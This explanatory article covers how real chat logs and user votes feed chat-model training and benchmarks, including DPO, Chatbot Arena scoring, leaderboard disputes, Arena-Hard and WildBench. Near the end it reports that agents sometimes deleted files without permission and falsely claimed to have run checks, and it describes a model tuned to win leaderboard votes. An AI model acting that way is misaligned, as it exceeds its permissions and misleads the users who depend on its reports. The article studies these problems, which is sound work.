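# Real user prompts and feedback as evaluation and training data for chat models

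## What do users leave behind when they talk to a chat model?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model further trained to answer people's messages. Users leave behind the requests they type, the complaints and corrections they send after a bad answer, and the ratings they give where the page has buttons for them. A chat log is a stored conversation between a real user and a chat model.

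Developers and researchers turn real requests from chat logs into tests for new models, and they train models on what users seemed to like or dislike. Both uses now have a substitute, because language models can write requests, answer them and grade the answers with no user present. Synthetic preference data consists of comparisons of answers in which models supply the labels, and often the prompts and answers too. It is cheap and available in any quantity. Real logs are noisy, often private and scarce outside the companies that run the models, but they record what somebody actually wanted. People disagree about how valuable that is.

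### One conversation, piece by piece

Suppose someone asks a chat model to write to their landlord about heating that has not worked for a week. The model produces a page-long letter that cites tenancy law and threatens to withhold rent. The user replies that this is far too long and they get on well with the landlord. The model writes a friendly three-sentence note, and the user clicks the thumbs-up button beneath it.

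The opening request is a prompt that stays useful long after the conversation ends, because anyone with the log can send it to another model and examine the response.

The user's reply to the letter is a follow-up, the user's next message after a model's answer. Nobody asked for an opinion, but a reader can infer from the reply that the letter failed because of its length and tone. A judgement inferred from what the user writes or does next is implicit feedback. It is often less obvious than in this reply. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which looks like a new request but also implies that the plot was inadequate.

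The thumbs up is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose through the interface. It applies only to the short note and doesn't include a reason.

The conversation also contains a preference for the note over the letter. It can be stored as a preference pair, which is one prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. That step takes some interpretation, because the user never had the two texts side by side. The model also wrote the note after learning that the landlord was on good terms with the tenant. The opening prompt does not mention this, and another tenant with the same prompt might have wanted the letter. A pair that keeps only the opening prompt leaves out the information that made the note better.

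Most conversations leave less behind than this one. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations with ChatGPT, of which only about 41% went beyond a single request and answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in that collection. In about 27%, the user tried a request again and gave the model some feedback, and 1.25% expressed praise. Sites built to collect judgements get more of them. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found a final vote in 36% of conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous models, and a reaction to an individual message in 13%.

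### From conversations to tests and training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. The rule can be an answer key for arithmetic problems, but there is no answer key for a letter to a landlord, so benchmark builders often use a judge model, which is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether their conversations were useful as training data. They trained Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on part of the collection and evaluated it on MT-bench, a benchmark graded by GPT-4. The new model averaged 6.35, compared with 6.13 for Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on other people's ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 scored 8.99, but it was grading its own answers, which is one reason to treat these scores with some caution.

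That experiment used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate chosen answers. Applied to the landlord conversation, SFT would make the short note more probable and ignore the letter. Preference methods would also use the letter, as an example of what to avoid.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers begin with SFT, sample pairs of answers from the resulting model and ask people which one they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise wins and losses into strength scores. Under this formula, the more one answer outscores the other, the more likely people are to prefer it. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat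 model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. The procedure needs several models at once and is often unstable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

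- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. This is the only part of the formula that training changes.
- $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training starts.
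- $\beta$ sets how tightly training ties the model to the reference. A larger value allows less drift.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The logarithm and the minus sign make the result small when the model favours the preferred answer.

When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the short note four times as probable as under the reference and the letter a quarter as probable, the input to $\sigma$ is about 0.28. Then $\sigma$ gives 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.56. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order count for more in each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could wreck the model's output.

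DPO needs no separate reward model because it can compare the rewards of two answers using only the probabilities that the chat model and the reference assign to them. The older method maximizes reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference. That problem has a known exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward of any answer as $\beta\log(p/p_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when they are compared. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement learning methods.

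The formula is the same whether a pair came from a vote, an inferred complaint or a judge model's verdict, so the quality of the result depends on the data.

### The public collections

Companies with popular chat models have by far the most logs and seldom release them. Outside researchers mostly rely on a few public collections.

**WildChat** is a dataset of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of AI models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree, on a consent page and again in a pop-up window, that the team could publish what they typed. The public dataset contains 1,039,785 conversations, collected from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. The team removed names,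 phone numbers and similar details and scrambled the IP addresses, but researchers can still use the scrambled addresses to guess which conversations came from the same person.

The latest version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and includes newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o and o1. Chen and colleagues note that it has no user ratings. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the ordinary public release leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations and holds only 3.20 million, or 2.87 million without exact duplicates. A filter for recurring wording kept only about 248,000 of the roughly 1.02 million English conversations added since the first version. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, trace sudden spikes late in the period to masses of prompts with identical templates, for jobs such as translation. This looks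 more like software calling the free service than like people chatting, so they end their main analysis at September 2024.

**LMSYS-Chat-1M** (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations from a free website where people could try 25 models without registering. The conversations took place from April to August 2023 and came from about 210,000 IP addresses. Visitors could talk to one model, pick two to compare, or vote between two anonymous models in Chatbot Arena. The dataset includes conversations from all three modes but not the votes. Almost half of the conversations (490,712) are with Vicuna-13B, because it was the site's default. Zheng and colleagues considered quarterly updates, but researchers in 2026 were still using the same five months of data, as in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026). The models' answers are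 therefore badly out of date, but the prompts have aged better, and anyone can put them to a current model.

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) converts existing collections, including WildChat, into one format and adds conversations recorded by a browser extension on several chat sites. Users of the extension can rate whole conversations, and on some sites single answers, with a thumbs up or down. They have 24 hours to delete anything before it leaves their computer. In 2024 ShareLM had over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models, but the extension still had few users. Over a million of the conversations came from WildChat, so adding the sizes of the two collections would count these twice. Later data includes conversations from the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude websites, which *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) draws on.

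*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller collection of 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial services had made public through share links. The compar:IA team, whose collection is also smaller, publishes conversations, votes and reactions to individual messages as three separate datasets. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the material in French.

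### Why the site shapes the prompts

People who visit a site to compare models ask different things from people who have a job to finish. Zheng and colleagues describe most LMSYS-Chat-1M users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and they published a model ranking partly to keep these users coming back. Liu and colleagues find that LMSYS-Chat-1M has more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, while WildChat has longer conversations with more complex instructions.

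Message lengths fit that description. Zhao and colleagues counted an average of 296 tokens (words or pieces of words) per user message in WildChat and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Lengths in WildChat vary enormously, so a minority of very long messages, probably pasted documents and templates, must account for much of the gap. Topics also differ. In a sample of English WildChat conversations, 62% of opening requests were for creative writing or help with writing and 7% were for code, while coding and software made up the largest group of topics on the LMSYS site. The two teams classified prompts differently, so the comparison is rough. *WildVis* (2024), which applied one tool to both collections, also found the writing in WildChat more creative. It identified a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

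WildChat is also a skewed sample of daily life, because it attracted people who wanted to use GPT-4 for free and without logging in. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that these users may have had little money, lived where ChatGPT is banned, or wanted to push the model towards prohibited content. On compar:IA, science, technology and education account for 32% of prompts, which Termignon and colleagues attribute to heavy use in schools. A test built from any of these sites therefore measures how well a model serves that site's users and their reasons for using it.

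### Who wrote it, who answered, who judged

"Real" and "synthetic" are loose labels because a data point can include a prompt, answers and judgments of those answers, and each can come from a different source. Volunteers produced all three for OpenAssistant Conversations, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out of ShareLM because it records people talking to people. Chatbot Arena Conversations contains 33,000 conversations with users' votes on models' answers. Arena-Hard-200 is a benchmark of 200 user prompts on which GPT-4 scores the answers. UltraFeedback is a training set of model answers rated by GPT-4, with prompts from a mixture of sources. UltraChat consists entirely of model-written conversations.

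| Prompt | Answers | Judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | People | OpenAssistant Conversations |
| People | Models | People | Chatbot Arena Conversations |
| People | Models | Model | Arena-Hard-200 |
| People | Models | None | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| People and models | Models | Model | UltraFeedback |
| Models | Models | None | UltraChat |

These rows separate human work from model work too neatly. Arena-Hard-200 consists of 200 human prompts that models chose from a much larger pool. A person usually writes the instructions that a judge model follows. In WildFeedback, a single pair draws on complaints from WildChat users and a preferred answer from a model.

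Researchers also keep users' messages and replace the model's replies. *WildChat-50m* adds answers from over 50 open models to WildChat's prompts. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages from WildChat but had a Llama model rewrite ChatGPT's replies, to avoid training on OpenAI's output. The complaints in these conversations are real, but they refer to ChatGPT's original replies rather than the rewritten ones. The same team found no open collection of real users working on hard math problems, so it built conversations from a problem in an existing test, a model's faulty solution, and a simulated user who points to the step that human annotators had marked as wrong.

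## How do live user votes become a ranking of models?

The best-known use of explicit feedback is a public leaderboard that began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The project later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote, and a statistical procedure turns the votes into one score per model. AI companies cite these scores when they launch models, and at least one has tuned a model to raise its score.

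### From a vote to a score

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the votes to study whether people's standards are rising, and describes how the site collects them. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

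In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they asked users to compare answers because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same grading scale. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes are based on a single exchange.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which takes the strength of the opponent into account:

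$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' scores. The number 400 comes from the Elo system used in chess, and makes a 400-point gap correspond to odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-scored model. The odds depend only on the gap, so adding 100 points to every model's score would not change them.

Rearranging the formula gives the gap for any win rate $p$:

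$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If model A wins 70% of its votes against model B, its odds of winning are 70/30, or 2.33. The base-10 logarithm of 2.33 is 0.368, and multiplying by 400 gives a gap of 147 points. Gaps near the top of the leaderboard are usually much smaller, with win rates close to 50%.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
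| 100 | 64% |
| 147 | 70% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats a third model, C, 70% of the time, the gap between A and C should be 294 points, and A should win about 84% of their battles. Real votes may not fit this pattern, because models are good at different things. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b-chat on small samples of Arena prompts. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. These results imply gaps of almost 590 points and 23 points, so a single overall score depends heavily on what visitors ask.

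With many models, a computer searches for the scores that best explain all the votes. Each vote adds a penalty, and the less likely the scores made that outcome, the larger the penalty. The best scores are those with the lowest total penalty. The site shows some pairs more often than others, partly because votes between closely matched models are more informative. Chiang and colleagues therefore give less weight to each vote on a frequently shown pair.

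A ranking needs a rule for votes with no winner. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which fits its own rankings to Arena votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model and drops the "both are bad" votes. Dropping them makes sense for a ranking, but it discards the only votes in which people said neither answer was good enough.

### How certain is a rank?

Scores are estimates from a limited number of votes, so Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each one. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* code, released in December 2025, includes an example based on votes published in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1124 points and an interval of 1118 to 1131. An earlier preview of the same model is second, with 1098 points and an interval of 1082 to 1114. The intervals do not overlap, so the lead is unlikely to be luck, but it implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro has a win rate of only 54%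 against the preview.

The places below are much less certain. OpenAI's o3 comes fourth with 1079 points, and three more models are within five points of it. Since November 2025, Arena has published a "rank spread" beside each rank to show this uncertainty. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's does for o3, so o3's best possible rank is second. A model's worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Eight others in the top ten have intervals that do so for o3, so its worst possible rank is ninth or lower.

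These intervals account only for random variation in the votes. A bias shared by all voters, such as choosing the longer answer, would not widen them.

### Taking style out of the score

Arena tries to correct for that habit with style control, which adds length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model as extra terms. In simplified form:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 d_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 d_{\text{format}}$$

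- $P$ is the probability that A beats B.
- $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' strengths with style taken out.
- $d_{\text{length}}$ is the difference in length between the two answers in that battle, and $d_{\text{format}}$ is the difference in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text.
- $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how far those differences sway voters. The computer estimates them from the votes at the same time as the strengths.

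The estimate is possible because the same model writes long answers in some battles and short ones in others. Suppose model A usually writes more than model B and wins 70% of their battles, but the fit predicts that it would win only 62% if their answers were equally long and similarly formatted. A's lead then falls from 147 points to 85. This adjustment lowers the rank of models that win mainly by writing more and raises that of concise ones.

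Adjusting for length may unfairly lower the score of a thorough model, because some long answers are better for containing more useful material. The fit cannot separate voters' preference for length from their preference for the extra detail. Arena says that rewarding style is not wrong, since communicating well is part of a chat model's job, and that the more serious concern is polished answers that hide errors.

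### Private tests and selective reporting

Style control does not address how companies choose which models to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that Arena's practices gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that their own model appeared less often than they expected.

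"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena without publishing all the scores. In battles collected from January to March 2025, it found 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It found none from academic labs.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is probably partly luck. The size of the effect depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high on average. In its reply to the paper, Arena gives a similar figure of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that the effect fades as new votes arrive.

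Singh and colleagues report much bigger gains from a simulation in which the versions differ in quality. The gain is about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text, but about 100 points from only 10 in a summary box. Arena objects that they chose the amount of variation between versions arbitrarily, and that this choice determines the size of the gain. That seems a fair criticism of the numbers.

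If the versions of a model really differ, a company can keep the one voters like best, and new votes will confirm its high score. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues consider it overfitting, meaning that a model improves on the test without improving in general. Which of them is right depends on whether the version that wins votes is also better for people's actual work, which the scores alone can't show.

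Singh and colleagues also ran two small experiments on the live site. They entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also entered two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097. Arena attributes the difference between the identical models to ordinary noise because their intervals overlap. The intervals for the two larger versions also overlap slightly. The experiments are stronger evidence that a difference of a few places on the leaderboard means little than that private testing produces a large gain.

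Arena first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison quoted that response on his blog and objected that it skipped the main issue, because companies could still test dozens of models and leave the weaker scores unpublished. In a longer reply, Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that any company can test as many versions as the site has room for, that its rules had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI.

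Arena promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several versions. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by setting a strict limit, for example three versions at a time, and publishing every score permanently.

### Who gets the data?

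Every battle also sends a real user's prompt to the companies whose models answer it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. On its busiest day, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The researchers also found that Arena had in effect retired 205 models without announcing it, although its official list of retired models had only 47.

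Arena replied that open models had received 40.9% of the battles and that the paper had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's own shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena agrees that it shows the best models more often, which it says makes the site better for visitors. It also promised to mark retired models clearly.

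To test whether the data was useful, Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena notes that a language model judges the answers on Arena-Hard, so the result does not prove that the same training would win human votes. It does suggest that a company with many Arena prompts can improve its models specifically on that kind of prompt.

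### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 the leaderboard showed a high score for "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version that Meta had optimised for human preference. The public could download only a different version of the model.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena also added the downloadable version to the site and changed its policies. Surge AI, a data-labelling company with an interest in criticising free public votes, reports that the tuned model answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, without giving a time.

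The episode illustrates the argument over private testing. The experimental model's score probably reflected a real preference for its answers, since it still came ninth in the votes that LMArena released that July. The problem was that readers of the leaderboard thought the score belonged to a model they could use.

### Can someone rig the votes?

Anyone can vote without proving who they are, so a company or its fans could try to push a model up the ranking, but they would first have to recognise it. Arena hides the models' names and discards votes from conversations that mention a model or its maker. This blocks the simplest way to identify a model, which is to ask it. Singh and colleagues still attributed dozens of anonymous test models to particular companies, so a determined outsider can sometimes tell whose model is answering.

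A few votes can change the ranking when models have close scores. If a model has 3,000 votes and wins exactly half of them, turning 30 of its losses into wins would raise its win rate to 51% and its score by about 7 points. That is more than the gap between fourth and seventh place in the July 2025 list. Deleting those 30 losses instead would raise the score by half as much. So when the top two models are only a point or two apart, removing a few well-chosen votes can change which one is first. Overturning Gemini 2.5 Pro's 26-point lead would have required changing or removing far more votes.

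Chiang and colleagues built an early test for suspicious voters. It measures how unusual each of a person's votes is compared with other people's votes on the same two models, and combines the results as that person keeps voting. They tried it on 25 ordinary users and 25 who had typed nonsense or repeated "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the 25 odd users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. Chiang and colleagues call the method effective, but it missed almost half of the odd users, who were not trying to hide. Someone who voted normally most of the time and cheated only for one model would be harder to catch.

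### A business that ranks its customers

Arena has grown a lot since these disputes began. It had about 240,000 votes in January 2024. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reports 50 million by January 2026, including votes on images, video and web design. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

In September 2025 Arena started selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed reports on how models perform with Arena's users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay according to use, and that annualised revenue reached 100 million dollars within eight months of launch. In October 2026 investors valued the company at 3.1 billion dollars.

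Arena has a conflict of interest because it earns money from companies whose models it ranks. *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* recounts an allegation, which Arena "vehemently denied", that its partnerships with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had helped those companies game the leaderboard. The allegation comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, whose data ends five months before the paid service began and so cannot show whether paying customers now get better treatment.

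Arena has published its ranking code, samples of its votes and, in April 2026, the full history of its leaderboards. Outsiders can recompute scores from the published votes, but this does not reveal how many private versions a company tried first.

Arena also trains models with its votes. In October 2026 it described a training method that used 5 million votes on images and lifted one image generator, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's own leaderboard. This shows that votes can improve a model, but it also means that Arena now helps train some of the models it ranks.

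### Ranking agents without pairwise votes

Side-by-side voting works less well for agents, models that carry out long jobs with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Few people want to read through two attempts at building a website before choosing one. In June 2026 Arena introduced a separate leaderboard for agents, based on five signals from ordinary work sessions:

- whether the user clicked approve or disapprove at the end of a task
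- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it
- how many attempts the agent needed to recover from a failed command
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that did not exist

The site assigns a model to each session at random. If people chose their own models, the best model might get the hardest jobs and look worse than it was. For each model, Arena compares the results of its sessions with the results expected from a model picked at random, then averages the differences across the signals. In one week the site recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code. Arena revised the signals in November 2026.

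In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures whether agents act as their users intended. According to the company, the index covers 27 models and 90,000 real sessions, and newer generations score better. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. The Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) says that several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

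User votes would be a poor way to find false claims that the work is finished, because a user who believes such a claim has no reason to complain.

### What does one vote measure?

A vote records which of two answers one person preferred, usually without looking anything up. Chiang and colleagues compared these votes with the choices of Berkeley graduate students, who spent three to five minutes on each pair of answers and checked the facts online. The voters agreed with the students in 73% to 83% of cases, while two students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors.

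Those agreement rates somewhat overstate how well voters judged the answers, because GPT-4-Turbo was in every battle and usually won. Against Llama-2-13b, it won 81% of the public votes and 89% of one student's. Two people who favoured it that often, but otherwise chose at random, would agree about 75% of the time. The voters and the student agreed 73% of the time. In the other three comparisons between voters and students, agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points above chance. A single vote is therefore weak evidence about which answer was better, although thousands of votes together can identify the stronger model.

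Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, a worse result than the students'. In one case, the winning answer contained an invented detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. The company's commercial interest and the gap between its result and the students' are both reasons for caution.

In July 2026, Arena acknowledged that votes may not reflect factual accuracy, because checking claims by hand takes too long. It had language models with web search check more than 2 million claims from users' conversations. Answers in the text arena contained about five claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers.

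The default ranking uses only votes, but visitors can now switch to a version that gives votes a weight of 75% and factual accuracy 25%. Accuracy and popularity were only weakly related. As accuracy gets more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models rise or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fall or hold steady.

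## How is a fixed benchmark built from chat logs and scored?

Live voting is too slow for a team that has trained ten versions of a model and wants to pick one by the next day. A fixed benchmark is much faster because it uses stored prompts and a judge model instead of waiting for visitors to write prompts and vote. The two best-known are Arena-Hard, built from Chatbot Arena prompts, and WildBench, built from WildChat. In 2024, testing one model cost about $25 on Arena-Hard and $5 for the cheaper of WildBench's two scores.

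### Arena-Hard: from 200,000 queries to 500 prompts

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, released the first version of Arena-Hard in April 2024. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how the group selected the prompts, a procedure that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks*, call BenchBuilder:

1. An embedding model converts each of 200,000 user queries into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clustering software then groups neighbouring queries into more than 4,000 topics.
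2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt against seven criteria and give it a point for each one it meets.
3. The pipeline averages the points within each topic and keeps 250 topics that average at least 6 out of 7.
4. It draws two prompts at random from each of these topics, which makes 500.

The seven criteria are specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while vague ones such as "Design Styles and Influences" scored low.

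To test the criteria, LMSYS took 50 prompts at each score and had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 won more often on prompts with higher scores, and other pairs of stronger and weaker models showed the same trend. The criteria therefore identify prompts on which a stronger model wins more often, but they don't measure how often people ask such prompts.

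### From verdicts to a score

Each tested model answers all 500 prompts, and the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In the first version, v0.1, the baseline was GPT-4-0314 and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo. The judge chooses among five verdicts: A is much better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is much better. It judges each pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, so each tested model receives 1,000 verdicts.

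*SP^2DPO* (2026) reproduces the judge's instructions. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares both answers with it and corrects their mistakes. It then considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, and how creative they are if that matters. When a prompt is ambiguous, a clarifying question counts as more helpful than an answer based on assumptions.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, gives the weights that Arena-Hard attaches to the verdicts. Strong verdicts carry triple the weight of slight ones, and each tie is split evenly between the two models. Without any correction for style, the score is the weighted share of wins:

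$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{3W + w + \tfrac{1}{2}t}{3W + w + t + l + 3L}$$

Here $W$ and $w$ are the numbers of strong and slight wins, $t$ is the number of ties, and $l$ and $L$ are the numbers of slight and strong losses. Suppose a model gets two strong wins, three slight wins, one tie, three slight losses and one strong loss. The numerator is 6 + 3 + 0.5 = 9.5, the denominator is 6 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 16, and the score is 59. Counting strong and slight results equally would give 55.

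LMSYS computed the scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and converting each model's strength into a win rate against the baseline. When every model faces only the baseline, this gives essentially the same number as calculating the win rate directly from the verdicts. To estimate uncertainty, LMSYS repeated the calculation on 100 random resamples of the verdicts. In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo led with 82.6, Claude 3 Opus had 60.4, and the baseline had 50 by definition.

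### What version 2.0 changed

Papers published in 2026 use version 2.0, which has a harder main section and a new creative writing section. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives the total as 750 prompts. The main section has 500 of these, which leaves 250 for creative writing. Yorke counts 253 coding prompts and 247 mathematics prompts in the main section.

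Version 2.0 also uses stronger baseline models. Recent models would beat the old GPT-4 baseline so often that their scores would bunch near 100. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's o3-mini as the baseline for hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing, with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge. Version 2.0 can also apply Arena's style control. According to Yorke, the documentation lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official setup, but the code defaults to GPT-4.1.

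Researchers often change Arena-Hard's setup but keep its name. *SPARD* (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge and o1 as the baseline for creative writing. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) graded answers from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language quality. The *arena hard* documentation for EvalScope, a testing tool, still lists version 0.1 with its original judge and baseline. "Arena-Hard" scores are comparable only if the version, judge, baseline and grading method match.

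### WildBench: from a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, objected that more than 57% of Arena-Hard v0.1 was coding and debugging. They wanted hard tasks in roughly the proportions in which WildChat users asked for them, and began by removing:

- requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000
- conversations of more than five turns, which tend to wander between topics
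- conversations that were toxic or not in English
- requests that were nearly identical to another one
- all but the last conversation from each device, so that heavy users did not dominate

GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then analysed the knowledge and reasoning that each remaining task required and rated its difficulty on a five-point scale. Lin and colleagues dropped a task only if all three models rated it "easy" or "very easy". They drew 1,500 of the other tasks at random, keeping the mix of categories close to WildChat's. Human reviewers, helped by GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of what each user wanted, removed nonsensical tasks. That left 1,024 tasks in the benchmark's second version, released in May 2024.

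The average request in these tasks has 979 characters, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard v0.1, and some tasks include up to four earlier turns of the conversation. The earlier replies came from ChatGPT, so the tested model has to continue a conversation that the user began with another model.

Each task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which the judge goes through before reaching its verdict. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus contributed questions, to reduce the influence of either model's preferences, and people reviewed the checklists. One user asked for a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words about the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. The checklist includes questions about the word count, the poetic language and the historical references.

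The models wrote these questions from the user's request, so a checklist can't include a wish that the user revealed only later. For the landlord letter, the checklist might include a question about whether the letter mentions the broken heating, but not one about whether it keeps a good relationship with the landlord. Other researchers base checklists on users' complaints to include such wishes.

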